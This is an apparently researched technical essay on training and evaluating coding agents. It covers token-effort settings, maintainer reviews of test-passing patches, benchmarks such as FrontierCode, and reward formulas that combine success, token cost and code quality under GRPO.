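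A higher effort setting can improve results modestly but take much longer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that on CursorBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% at its default setting and 64.8% at its highest, while GPT-5.5 scored 59.2% and 64.3%. On a different set of coding tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 averaged 8.8 minutes per task at medium effort and 17.7 minutes at maximum.

Aggarwal and Welleck's method is one way to train such a setting. The developer states a budget in the prompt and rewards the model for keeping to it, so the model learns to work at several lengths. A developer could also write "low" or "high" in the prompt and adjust the penalty to match, so that a long successful rollout would lose a lot of reward at low effort and little or none at high effort.

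An exact token budget is harder to apply to a coding agent than to a reasoning model, because the length of the test output and the number of files the agent will have to open aren't known in advance. The agent might reach its limit halfway through an edit and leave the code broken. A general setting for token use lets the agent finish, but the user can't predict the bill as precisely.

Effort levels also partly address the objection that developers can't know what a saved token is worth to someone else. The user can choose high effort for a difficult security fix and low effort for a label change. But the developer still decides how much accuracy the agent should give up at each level, and the user has to guess how hard the task is before the agent has opened any files.

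## Does code that passes its tests meet a maintainer's standard?

Using judges and rubrics to reward code quality is only worthwhile if agents often write code that passes its tests but that a maintainer would reject. The most direct way to find out is to show maintainers patches that passed their tests and ask whether they would merge them.

### What maintainers did with passing patches

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a review of whether code that passes its tests meets a maintainer's standard. METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI models, ran the review.

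1. METR collected attempts by five models at 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the issues came from three Python projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.
2. It kept the 265 patches that passed the benchmark's tests and deleted any leftover debugging files.
3. Four active maintainers of these projects reviewed the patches on GitHub. METR didn't tell them who had written each one. They either accepted a patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.
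4. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers. The projects had merged all of these in the past, so rejections of them gave METR a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary.

About 57% of the agents' attempts passed the tests, but the share that the maintainers would merge was on average 34.9 percentage points lower. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly two in five of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human patches.

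METR adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency by dividing each merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjustment reduces the average gap to 24.2 points. METR concludes that maintainers would still not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

The adjustment uses only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be 13 points higher or lower than 68%. At 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 17 points, and at 81% it would be about 30. The gap also varied between projects. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so it's impossible to tell from these figures whether the project or the reviewer was strict.

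Some of the rejections were probably a matter of taste. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches but rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore tried a looser standard that counted any patch more than 80% of the way there as a success. The agents' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores, so fussiness over final details doesn't explain most of the gap.

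The maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the issue or for breaking other code, and others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

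If training on tests improved test scores without improving the code, the gap between test scores and merge rates should widen over time. METR found only weak evidence that it does. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR included only models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error.

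METR favoured the agents by removing their debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. But the agents were at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. If so, some of the gap could be closed without changing the reward. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may differ for newer ones.

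### Tests that reject good patches

In its main comparison, METR assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues. They found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests, and correcting for that rate barely changed the results.

OpenAI found many more such errors in February 2026, when it audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

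OpenAI looked for errors where they were most likely, and METR's 27 issues weren't a random sample either, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable. But if tests reject more good patches than METR assumed, its figures understate how much mergeable code agents write, and the gap is somewhat smaller.

Benchmarks can reduce the risk of rejecting valid solutions by telling the agent more about what the tests will check. For SWE-bench Pro, human experts turn each code change into a problem statement and a list of requirements, and sometimes specify the interface that the solution must provide (Scale Labs, *SWE-Bench Pro*). This makes the tests fairer, but it also settles questions that a real request would leave to the agent. Cursor says that public benchmarks either penalize valid alternatives or avoid the problem with unnaturally explicit prompts.

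### Larger changes from shorter requests

The tasks in CursorBench, which come from Cursor's own engineers, differ from those in public benchmarks in two ways that matter to a reviewer:

| | CursorBench | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed in the reference solution | 181 | 7–10 |
| Median length of the request, in characters | 390 | 1,185–3,055 |

In one task, an engineer reports that a job's second and third attempts succeeded, but the job still ended with an error message that all three had failed. The agent has to read the code alongside production logs, which include unrelated warnings, and work out that a build tool translated part of the code incorrectly.

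A reviewer can find more to object to in a change of 181 lines than in a change of ten, and a short request leaves more of the design to the agent. The human patches in METR's review changed about 17 lines on average, so the gap between passing tests and meeting a maintainer's standard may be wider in everyday work. CursorBench doesn't test this directly, because Cursor grades the results with its own quality measures and hasn't published maintainers' verdicts on them. It is also an internal benchmark from a company that sells coding models, based on the habits of one group of engineers.

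### A benchmark for mergeable code

Cognition, the maker of Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for projects they look after, and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a short description of the task along with the project's guidelines on testing and style. FrontierCode then grades its patch on six axes:

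| Axis | What the grader checks | How it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Does the patch solve the problem? | Runs hidden tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to details such as the agent's function names |
| Regression safety | Does it break anything that worked before? | Runs a command that must succeed |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Does it pass the project's build, lint and style checks? | Runs a command that must succeed |
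| Test correctness | Do the agent's own tests capture the desired behaviour? | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with a language model's review |
| Code quality | Is it readable, well designed and in keeping with the codebase? | Asks a language model to score it against written instructions |

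Each criterion is either a blocker, which the maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, such as a style preference. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

The check on the agent's own tests catches those that would pass even if the bug were still there. But a test can fail on the old code without being useful. If the task is to add a function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test never checks what the function returns.

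Each task's author looks for weaknesses in the grading by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid one that differs from the reference. If the bad solution passes or the valid one fails, the author revises the criteria. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to check that their scores spread out as intended.

At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the 50 hardest and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Cognition ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reported each model's average at its best level.

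These scores don't show how often working code falls short of a maintainer's standard, because a patch gets zero both when it doesn't work and when it works but fails a blocking requirement on scope or quality. METR's study measures this more directly because its maintainers reviewed patches that had already passed their tests.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Version 1.1 gives a score of zero to agents that look up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduces stricter criteria and larger tasks. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

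| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Six models that scored within eight points of one another on version 1.1 are almost 22 points apart on version 2.0. Cognition changed the size of the tasks and the strictness of the grading at the same time, so the drops in score can't be attributed to code quality alone.

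### Working code that fails a blocker

One FrontierCode task shows how a maintainer can reject code that does exactly what it should. In a C++ program that prints warnings from many places, the agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel for diagnostic messages. The agent must use this function for every warning in the codebase.

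Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified example:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "References may break.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
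std::cerr << "References may break.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, but the second one misses a blocker and scores zero. Lu and colleagues explain that it assumes `LOG_WARNING()` always writes to standard error. If someone later changes the function to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file while the rest still appears on the screen.

This objection is reasonable, and many programmers would share it, but it is less clear whether it should block the patch. Another maintainer might merge the code and leave a comment, or decide that nobody will ever redirect the warnings. If this criterion were a non-blocker, the same patch could earn most of the marks.

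The disagreement is about how likely a future change is and how much trouble it would cause, which no test of the program's current behaviour can settle. But once the maintainer has decided that the issue matters, a program can enforce the rule by searching the patch for warning text written directly to standard error. In this example, the maintainer uses taste to choose the rule and to decide that breaking it should block the patch.

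### How far to trust FrontierCode

Cognition trains its own coding models, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure them. Maintainers chose the tasks, but Cognition's researchers gave each one its final review, and the company runs the evaluation. But the published results don't obviously favour its own model, SWE-2, which came third of the six models on version 1.1 and last on version 2.0. SWE-2 may have been better suited to the older tasks, or it may handle large changes less well.

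Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Outsiders therefore can't check whether other maintainers would agree with the blockers. Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode results from Cognition's data and marks the benchmark "Not enough info", so its listing doesn't independently confirm the scores.

The announcement is also inconsistent about how accurate the grading is. It claims an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro in one place and 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks in another. These claims differ because misclassifications also include false negatives. If a benchmark produces ten false positives and ten false negatives in every 100 attempts, cutting the false positives by 81% leaves 11.9 errors, which reduces total errors by about 40%.

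FrontierCode's strongest evidence is its individual criteria, which show in detail what some experienced maintainers ask for. The overall percentages depend on which requirements those maintainers treated as blockers and which as preferences, and only Cognition and the people it works with can check most of those choices.

### Agents building on their own code

The objection to the logging patch concerned what might happen when someone changes the code later. Researchers can test such objections by having the agent make the later changes.

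Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, test coding agents on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. In one, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Every step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one and has a time limit of two to four hours. Hidden tests check the new requirements and, in most tasks, recheck earlier behaviour. The agent solves a task only if it passes every step.

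Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps but solving only 18.5% of the tasks. Across the nine models tested, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

Poor early code could produce this pattern by making later work harder, but there are other possible causes. An unfixed bug can fail the recheck at every later step, even in well-organized code. Some tasks are also harder throughout, and weak models fail more often at every stage. If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 56.8% chance of passing each step regardless of the task, it would complete a typical eight-step task only about 1% of the time. Its actual rate was 18.5%, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks.

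A fairer test would compare agents on the same step, with some building on a good reference solution and others on their own earlier code. Zeng and colleagues plan to add this comparison. Their tests also mostly check the software's external behavior. A few checks inspect the source code, for example to confirm that the agent removed outdated features, and the migration tasks use tools such as linters. Even so, an agent could pass every step with code that a human would find very hard to follow. Zeng and colleagues note that other benchmarks built from chains of changes, including *SlopCodeBench* and *SWE-Chain*, also report that agents do worse as work accumulates.

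Developers who prefer tests to a judge can use chained tasks to reward some aspects of maintainability. If poor structure causes a later step to fail its tests, the agent receives less reward. But training this way would take a lot of time and compute, because the median time limit for a whole task is 16 hours and a method such as GRPO needs several rollouts of each task. A failure at the sixth step is also hard to trace to the earlier decision that caused it.

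### Which failures better tests would catch

An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), suggests that code can pass a real project's tests and still not be ready to merge. This matters because defenders of tests can argue that benchmark tests are a low bar and that real projects already have stricter automatic checks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as they stood. They estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with the 1.3 hours per task the original programmers had taken.

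Here are the problems METR found, along with the automatic check that might catch each one:

| Problem | Patches that passed (4) | Patches that failed (11) | Possible automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 25% | 100% | More tests of behaviour |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% | Run the agent's tests on the old code and measure how much of the new code they exercise |
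| Linting, formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% | The project's linter and type checker |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% | Can detect missing documentation, but not a misleading explanation |
| Verbose, brittle or hard to maintain | 50% | 64% | Size limits catch some cases, but most need a reader |

Formatting and typing errors are the easiest to catch, since many projects already run programs that find them. Among the patches that METR's maintainers rejected in the later study, more tests would catch some of those that had bugs or broke other code. Limits on which files an agent may edit can stop some needless changes. A developer could add all of these to the reward without using a judge model.

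Three of the four passing patches still had inadequate documentation, and two had further quality problems. Problems outside core functionality were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones, so the test results were little help in predicting them. The sample is tiny, though, and both projects have high standards that smaller projects may not share.

More tests won't necessarily help if the agent writes them. Zeng and colleagues found that an agent's tests often repeat its misreading of the specification. In runs that passed, the agent was more likely to have checked its work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the behaviour of the original program.

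Stricter checks can also reject good work. For example, a limit of 50 changed lines would block a legitimate fix that needs 60. FrontierCode's maintainers dealt with such cases one task at a time. At 40 hours per task, doing the same for the 807,693 training tasks that Chen and colleagues collected would take more than 32 million hours. Linters and type checkers take much less work because a project can set them up once and use them for every task. Checks that depend on what a particular request requires are harder to scale, and developers most often use a judge model for them.

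## How should success, cost and quality be combined into one score?

Tests, a judge and a token count give three measurements of each rollout, but GRPO needs a single reward. The formula that combines them determines, for example, whether a failure that used few tokens scores higher than a success that used many. Masud and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed commonly used a fixed weighted sum and rarely reported putting the terms on a common scale before adding them.

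### Five formulas for success and cost

Suppose an agent attempts a task four times. Two attempts succeed, a quick one that uses 1 million tokens and a slow one that uses 3 million. The other two fail, a quick one that uses 0.5 million and a slow one that uses 2 million.

The simplest formula is a weighted sum. If s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, c is the number of tokens in millions, and p is the price of a million tokens in reward points, then

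**R = s − p · c**

At a price of 0.5, the slow success earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the quick failure earns 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the failure scores higher. In general, a failure that uses c_f tokens beats a success that uses c_s when −p · c_f > 1 − p · c_s, which rearranges to

**p · (c_s − c_f) > 1**

A failed rollout scores higher than a successful one if the extra token penalty on the successful one exceeds the reward for success. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 per million tokens, this happens when the successful rollout uses over 2 million more tokens. If rollouts can reach 10 million tokens, the penalty has to be 0.1 per million or less to prevent this.

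A success gate charges only successful rollouts:

**R = s · (1 − p · c)**

Failures now earn 0 however few tokens they use, so the agent gains nothing by failing quickly. But the slow success still earns −0.5, which is less than either failure. The gate has lowered its rank, because the slow failure no longer loses reward for using 2 million tokens. To prevent this, the developer has to cap the token penalty below 1, as Arora and Zanette do for reasoning models. If the longest rollout in the group loses 0.2 and the others lose reward in proportion to the tokens they use, the two successes earn 0.93 and 0.80.

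A product multiplies success by an efficiency score e(c) between 0 and 1:

**R = s · e(c)**

The capped gate is a product whose efficiency score never falls below 0.8. In other products, the efficiency score can fall to zero, and a slow success then earns no more than a failure.

Under strict priority, success always comes first, and token use only ranks rollouts with the same outcome. A weighted sum can do this if the developer resets the token penalty for each group so that using fewer tokens never adds as much reward as succeeding. Here, a penalty of 0.5 for the longest rollout, with the others penalized in proportion, works out to about 0.17 per million tokens. Shum and colleagues applied the same principle to their learned score, which could never raise a failure's reward above that of a pass.

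The developer can also set a limit on one measure and maximize the other. With a limit of B tokens per rollout, the reward is

**R = 1 if s = 1 and c ≤ B, otherwise 0**

The table shows the reward from each formula, followed by the advantage in brackets. The limit is 2 million tokens.

| Formula | Quick success | Slow success | Quick failure | Slow failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
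| Weighted sum | 0.50 (+1.50) | −0.50 (−0.35) | −0.25 (+0.12) | −1.00 (−1.27) |
| Gate without a cap | 0.50 (+1.41) | −0.50 (−1.41) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Gate with a cap | 0.93 (+1.15) | 0.80 (+0.84) | 0 (−0.99) | 0 (−0.99) |
| Strict priority | 0.83 (+1.31) | 0.50 (+0.59) | −0.08 (−0.68) | −0.33 (−1.22) |
| Limit per rollout | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |

The weighted sum makes the quick failure more likely and the slow success less likely. The gate without a cap discourages the slow success most, and the limit scores it as a failure. Only the capped gate and strict priority reinforce both successes while still favouring the quicker one. Unlike the capped gate, strict priority discourages the quick failure less than the slow one, which may teach the agent to abandon hopeless attempts sooner or to give up too early.

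A token limit can also apply to the average over many tasks. The training program then uses a weighted sum but adjusts the penalty per token automatically, raising it when the average is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. The developer chooses the limit instead of the penalty, and the agent can use more tokens on hard tasks if it uses fewer on easy ones. The four rollouts average 1.6 million tokens. If that were typical, a limit of 2 million would reduce the penalty to zero, and the slow success would keep its full reward. A very low limit could raise the penalty enough for failures to outrank successes again.

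### A product that gives half the successes nothing

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, use a product to shorten the reasoning of models that answer in a single turn. For each problem, they take the median length b of the correct answers. An answer of length n earns

**R = min(1, cos(πn / 2b) + 0.8) if it is correct and n < b, otherwise 0**

The rule works more like a length limit than a gradual penalty, even though it uses a cosine. Correct answers earn the full reward up to about 87% of the median length. The reward then falls to 0.8 just below the median and drops to zero at the median. In the group of four, the median of the two successes is 2 million tokens, so the quick success earns 1 and the other three rollouts earn 0.

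Setting the length limit at the median of a group's correct answers requires no tuning, because the limit adapts to each problem and tightens as the model's answers get shorter. But only answers shorter than the median get a reward. If three answers are correct, only the shortest gets one, and if just one is correct, it gets none. In that last case the model learns nothing from the group, even though a rare success on a hard problem is often the most useful kind.

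After training on maths problems with this rule, a 9-billion-parameter model wrote 46% fewer tokens across five benchmarks, and its average accuracy went from 82.82% to 82.80%. Adding the accuracy and token scores instead of multiplying them cut tokens by 41.7% and lowered accuracy to 80.83%.

That comparison doesn't test the ordinary weighted sum, because the token score was zero for wrong answers in both versions. The two versions differed on long correct answers, which earned 1 under the sum and 0 under the product. The product's two-point advantage in accuracy may also be partly chance, since changing the constant in the formula had effects of about the same size. Replacing 0.8 with 1.0 lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and replacing it with 0.4 lowered accuracy by 3.0. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a length budget that suits self-contained reasoning may be too tight for agents, which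 have to plan tool calls and recover from failed ones.

### Adding quality

Quality makes a plain sum riskier, because a failed rollout can now earn points for tidy code as well as for saving tokens. If q is a judge's score from 0 to 1 and a is its weight, a failure outranks a success when

**p · (c_s − c_f) + a · (q_f − q_s) > 1**

A success gate prevents this, provided successful rollouts always earn more than zero. But the developer still has to decide how much quality is worth relative to tokens. Suppose the judge gives the quick success 0.5 and the slow success 0.9, and successful rollouts earn

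**R = 1 + a · q − p · c**

The slow success scores 0.4 higher on quality than the fast one but uses 2 million more tokens. With a penalty of 0.1 per million tokens, it gets the higher combined score only if the quality weight, a, is above 0.5. When a is exactly 0.5, an extra 0.1 from the judge offsets half a million extra tokens, a trade-off the developer may not have calculated when choosing the weights.

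Multiplying quality by efficiency, rather than adding them, favours rollouts that do reasonably well on both. A rollout that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other has the same sum as one that scores 0.5 on both, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. This suits a developer who wants neither excellent code that takes too many tokens nor poor code that takes few. However, if a judge mistakenly gives a score of zero, the whole reward becomes zero.

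Another option is to turn the most important quality requirements into conditions for earning any reward, as FrontierCode does with its blockers. This leaves fewer weights to choose, but if no rollout in a group meets the conditions, every reward is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

A term's stated weight may not reflect its influence, because only differences within a group affect training. If a judge scores almost every patch between 0.75 and 0.85 while the token penalty ranges from 0 to 1, the penalty will dominate even if both terms have the same weight.

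### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's usual formula can also override the weights, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This turns a trivial saving in tokens into a full-size update, just as it does with a small difference in judge scores. For example, with a penalty of 0.5 per million tokens, two successful attempts that use 400,000 and 404,000 tokens get rewards of 0.800 and 0.798, but their advantages are +1 and −1.

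In fact, the price makes no difference at all when every rollout succeeds. Each reward is then 1 − p · c, so its distance from the mean is −p times the difference between its tokens and the average. The standard deviation is p times the standard deviation of the token counts. The advantage is one divided by the other, and p cancels:

**Aᵢ = −(cᵢ − average tokens) / (standard deviation of tokens)**

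Making the token penalty a thousand times smaller would not weaken the training updates from tasks the agent solves on every attempt. As the agent improves, there are more of these tasks, so more of its training depends entirely on small differences in token use.

Cursor dropped the division when training Composer 2 because small differences in behaviour "get massively upweighted" when every rollout is equally correct. Without the division, the two successes get advantages of +0.001 and −0.001, while a pass and a fail get +0.5 and −0.5. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write faster programs, and also dropped the division so that a single fluctuation in a timing measurement wouldn't produce a large update.

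Both teams removed another adjustment that affects length. The original version of GRPO averages each rollout's update over its tokens, so it penalizes each token in a failed 10,000-token rollout a tenth as much as each token in a failed 1,000-token rollout. This can make a model's failed attempts longer, even if the reward doesn't depend on length.

A different approach is to normalize each term separately and then add the results:

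**A = A_success + w · A_cost**

In the group of four, the success advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The cost advantages, calculated from the token counts, are +0.65 for the quick success, −1.43 for the slow success, +1.17 for the quick failure and −0.39 for the slow failure. The totals depend on w:

| Weight on cost | Quick success | Slow success | Quick failure | Slow failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
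| w = 0.3 | +1.20 | +0.57 | −0.65 | −1.12 |
| w = 1 | +1.65 | −0.43 | +0.17 | −1.39 |

The weight now means the same thing whether the developer counts tokens, seconds or dollars. But at w = 1, the quick failure again outranks the slow success. Li and colleagues use this kind of sum in their training method, HERO, then clip the total so that no success has a negative advantage and no failure has a positive one. In the second row, clipping would set both the slow success and the quick failure to zero.

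Separate normalization also doesn't fully solve the problem of trivial savings. With w = 0.3, the two successes that differ by 1% get advantages of +0.3 and −0.3. The resulting update is less than full-size, but still far too large for a 1% saving. A developer can avoid this by ignoring differences below some minimum, or by dividing token counts by a fixed number instead of the group's standard deviation.

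### What happened when researchers compared reward formulas

Chambon and colleagues published the most systematic comparison in July 2026. Their second goal besides correctness was the running speed of the finished program, not the tokens used to write it, and the model wrote each program in one attempt without running it. The problem is similar, though, because a developer still has to combine correctness with another goal.

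They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 competitive programming problems, using several reward formulas and the same enlarged set of tests. "Fast enough" meant ranking among the fastest 30% of human solutions. They then tested the models on 302 other problems:

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
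| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Sum of correctness and speed | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Correctness and speed as separate training goals | 30.3% | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Gate: speed counts only if the program is correct | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Limit: reward only if correct and fast enough | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sum produced more fast programs than training on correctness alone, but lowered correctness by 11 points. Chambon and colleagues attribute the drop to fast but wrong programs, which still earned part of the reward. The gate and the limit both beat the sum on every measure. The researchers saw the same pattern when they instead encouraged speed through their choice of which tests to run.

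The time limit worked surprisingly well. Correctness fell by less than a point, even though a correct but slow program earned no more than a wrong one. But some stricter limits, based on how long human solutions took on each test, reduced correctness by 17 to 27%. With these limits, so many groups had identical rewards that training became too slow, and the researchers stopped those runs halfway.

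When only correct programs were scored for speed, a continuous score worked less well than a simple fast-or-slow one. With the continuous score, 24.3% of the model's programs were correct and in the faster half, compared with 29.8% with the fast-or-slow score. The researchers think the coarser score filtered out noise in the timings. That argument is weaker for tokens because the provider counts them exactly, although the number a rollout needs still varies by chance.

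A larger difference is that running speed is a property of the finished program, while tokens are used in producing it. An agent penalized for tokens may skip a test run that would have caught a bug. The experiment is therefore good evidence for withholding secondary rewards from failed attempts, but it doesn't show that penalizing token use only in successful attempts would avoid lowering an agent's success rate.

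Training each of these models took eight machines about a day, so Chambon and colleagues first screened the candidate rewards in a simulation. They replaced the model's programs with human solutions of known speed and checked whether better solutions earned higher rewards. The measures that best predicted training results had rank correlations with them of 0.72 to 0.83 in absolute value. Developers of coding agents could similarly test a proposed formula on stored rollouts by counting how often it ranks a failure above a success.

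### One trade-off curve

In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (May 2026), Zheng, Chambon and colleagues also studied running speed. They always rewarded programs for passing every test used in training, but varied how large the test inputs could be. A slow program could pass if the inputs were small, but larger inputs required a more efficient method. They trained a separate model at each size limit and tested them all on the same full set of tests.

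On hard problems, training with a stricter reward led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers, so the overall solve rate hardly changed. The stricter reward moved models along a single trade-off curve between these two kinds of failure. The same happened with agents that worked in a terminal and could run code. The effect appeared only near the limit of a model's ability, starting with hard problems for a 32-billion-parameter model and with medium ones for a 7-billion-parameter model.

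The two studies share several researchers, but their results don't fully agree. In the July study, tightening the limit from the fastest 80% of human solutions to the fastest 30% left correctness at 46.2% while the share of fast programs rose. The mismatch may be because the July figures average over problems of all difficulties, which could hide a loss on the hardest ones. Together, the studies suggest that a poor formula, such as the sum, can leave a model worse than necessary on both goals. Adjusting a reasonable formula may mostly trade one kind of failure for another.

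The May study also produced models with intermediate trade-offs, without further training, by averaging the weights of a model trained with a loose reward and one trained with a strict reward. Extending the line between the two sets of weights past the strict model produced programs that ran 1.14 times as fast on problems that both models solved. If this also worked for token use, which the study didn't test, a developer could train two agents with different penalties for token use and create the intermediate ones the same way.

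### Extra terms that helped one model and hurt another

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, combined a reward based on tests with up to four others: whether the answer contained extractable code, whether the code had valid syntax, how it scored on an automatic style and error checker, and how closely it resembled a reference solution. They trained two diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly refining a partly hidden draft. These models wrote short programs and weren't agents.

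On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, adding other rewards to the tests had opposite effects on the two models:

| Model | Tests only | Tests plus other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | 14.9% | 8.4–10.8% |
| Dream-Coder | 3.6% | 3.9–11.1% |

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra reward terms help when tests alone give a model too little to learn from, as with Dream-Coder, and hinder learning when the tests are already informative. This is plausible, but the evidence covers only two models and one random seed, and the results varied a lot with the exact mix of rewards. On HumanEval, an easier benchmark, DiffuCoder scored 67.1% when trained on the automatic checker alone and 53.9% when trained on tests alone. Training on both, plus the rewards for extraction and syntax, gave only 54.1%.

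During training, the total reward rose mainly because the models learned to satisfy the easy terms, while the reward from tests stayed low. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the easy terms can dominate training. A rising total doesn't prove this, because a term has no effect on the advantages when every rollout gets full marks on it. An easy term can still distort training early on, while rollouts differ on it, or later, when an occasional formatting mistake outweighs a real difference in the code.

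Masud and colleagues recommend testing each reward term by removing it and measuring the effect on the outcome the developer cares about, not on the total reward. They also want researchers to report how much their results change when the weights change. Both practices would make it easier to tell whether a combination of terms works in general or only with one set of weights.

### Scoring the finished agent

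The same problem returns when someone compares finished agents. Li and colleagues use the score

**R / √(1 + C)**

where R is now the percentage of tasks solved and C is the average number of tokens per task, in millions. On SWE-bench Verified, it gives 16.6 to an agent that solves 29.2% of the tasks with 2.1 million tokens each, and 13.4 to one that solves 37.4% with 6.8 million. To tie with the cheaper agent, the more expensive one would have to solve 46.3%.

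That exchange rate has no basis in software development, and it changes with the unit chosen for C. If C is in tens of millions of tokens, the scores become 26.5 and 28.9, and the more successful agent scores higher. The formula also weights every token equally, although providers charge much less for cached input.

A single score isn't needed when one agent solves more tasks with fewer tokens. Here are six versions of an agent built on the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, all from Li and colleagues' experiments:

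| Version | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERO without its rules for putting success first | 29.2% | 2.1M | 16.6 |
| No training, with a limit on turns | 29.0% | 3.0M | 14.5 |
| No training, with a trimmed and summarized history | 31.4% | 3.2M | 15.3 |
| No training | 32.8% | 4.5M | 14.0 |
| GRPO with tests only | 37.4% | 6.8M | 13.4 |
| HERO | 40.0% | 4.5M | 17.1 |

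HERO solves more tasks than the untrained agent with the same number of tokens, and more tasks than the GRPO agent with fewer tokens. The agent with a turn limit uses more tokens than the first version in the table without solving more tasks. The choice among the remaining three versions depends on how much the user values a solved task. Plotting tasks solved against tokens used shows which agents are worth considering and lets the user make that choice.

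A user who knows what a fix is worth can then calculate a score suited to their own work:

**value per task = V · (share of tasks solved) − k · (tokens per task)**

Here V is the value of a fix in dollars and k is the price of a million tokens. The score is a weighted sum, which worked badly as a reward. It is safer here because it compares averages over many tasks and doesn't train an agent to save tokens by failing.

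Compared with the agent that solves 29.2% of tasks, the one that solves 37.4% uses about 57 million more tokens for each additional task it solves. If all those tokens were cached input at $0.20 per million, the price listed for Composer 2.5, each additional fix would cost about $11. If every wrong patch also wastes $5 of a reviewer's time, the more successful agent is worth choosing once a fix is worth about $6.50. The $11 and $6.50 figures would be higher in practice, because new input and output cost more than cached input.

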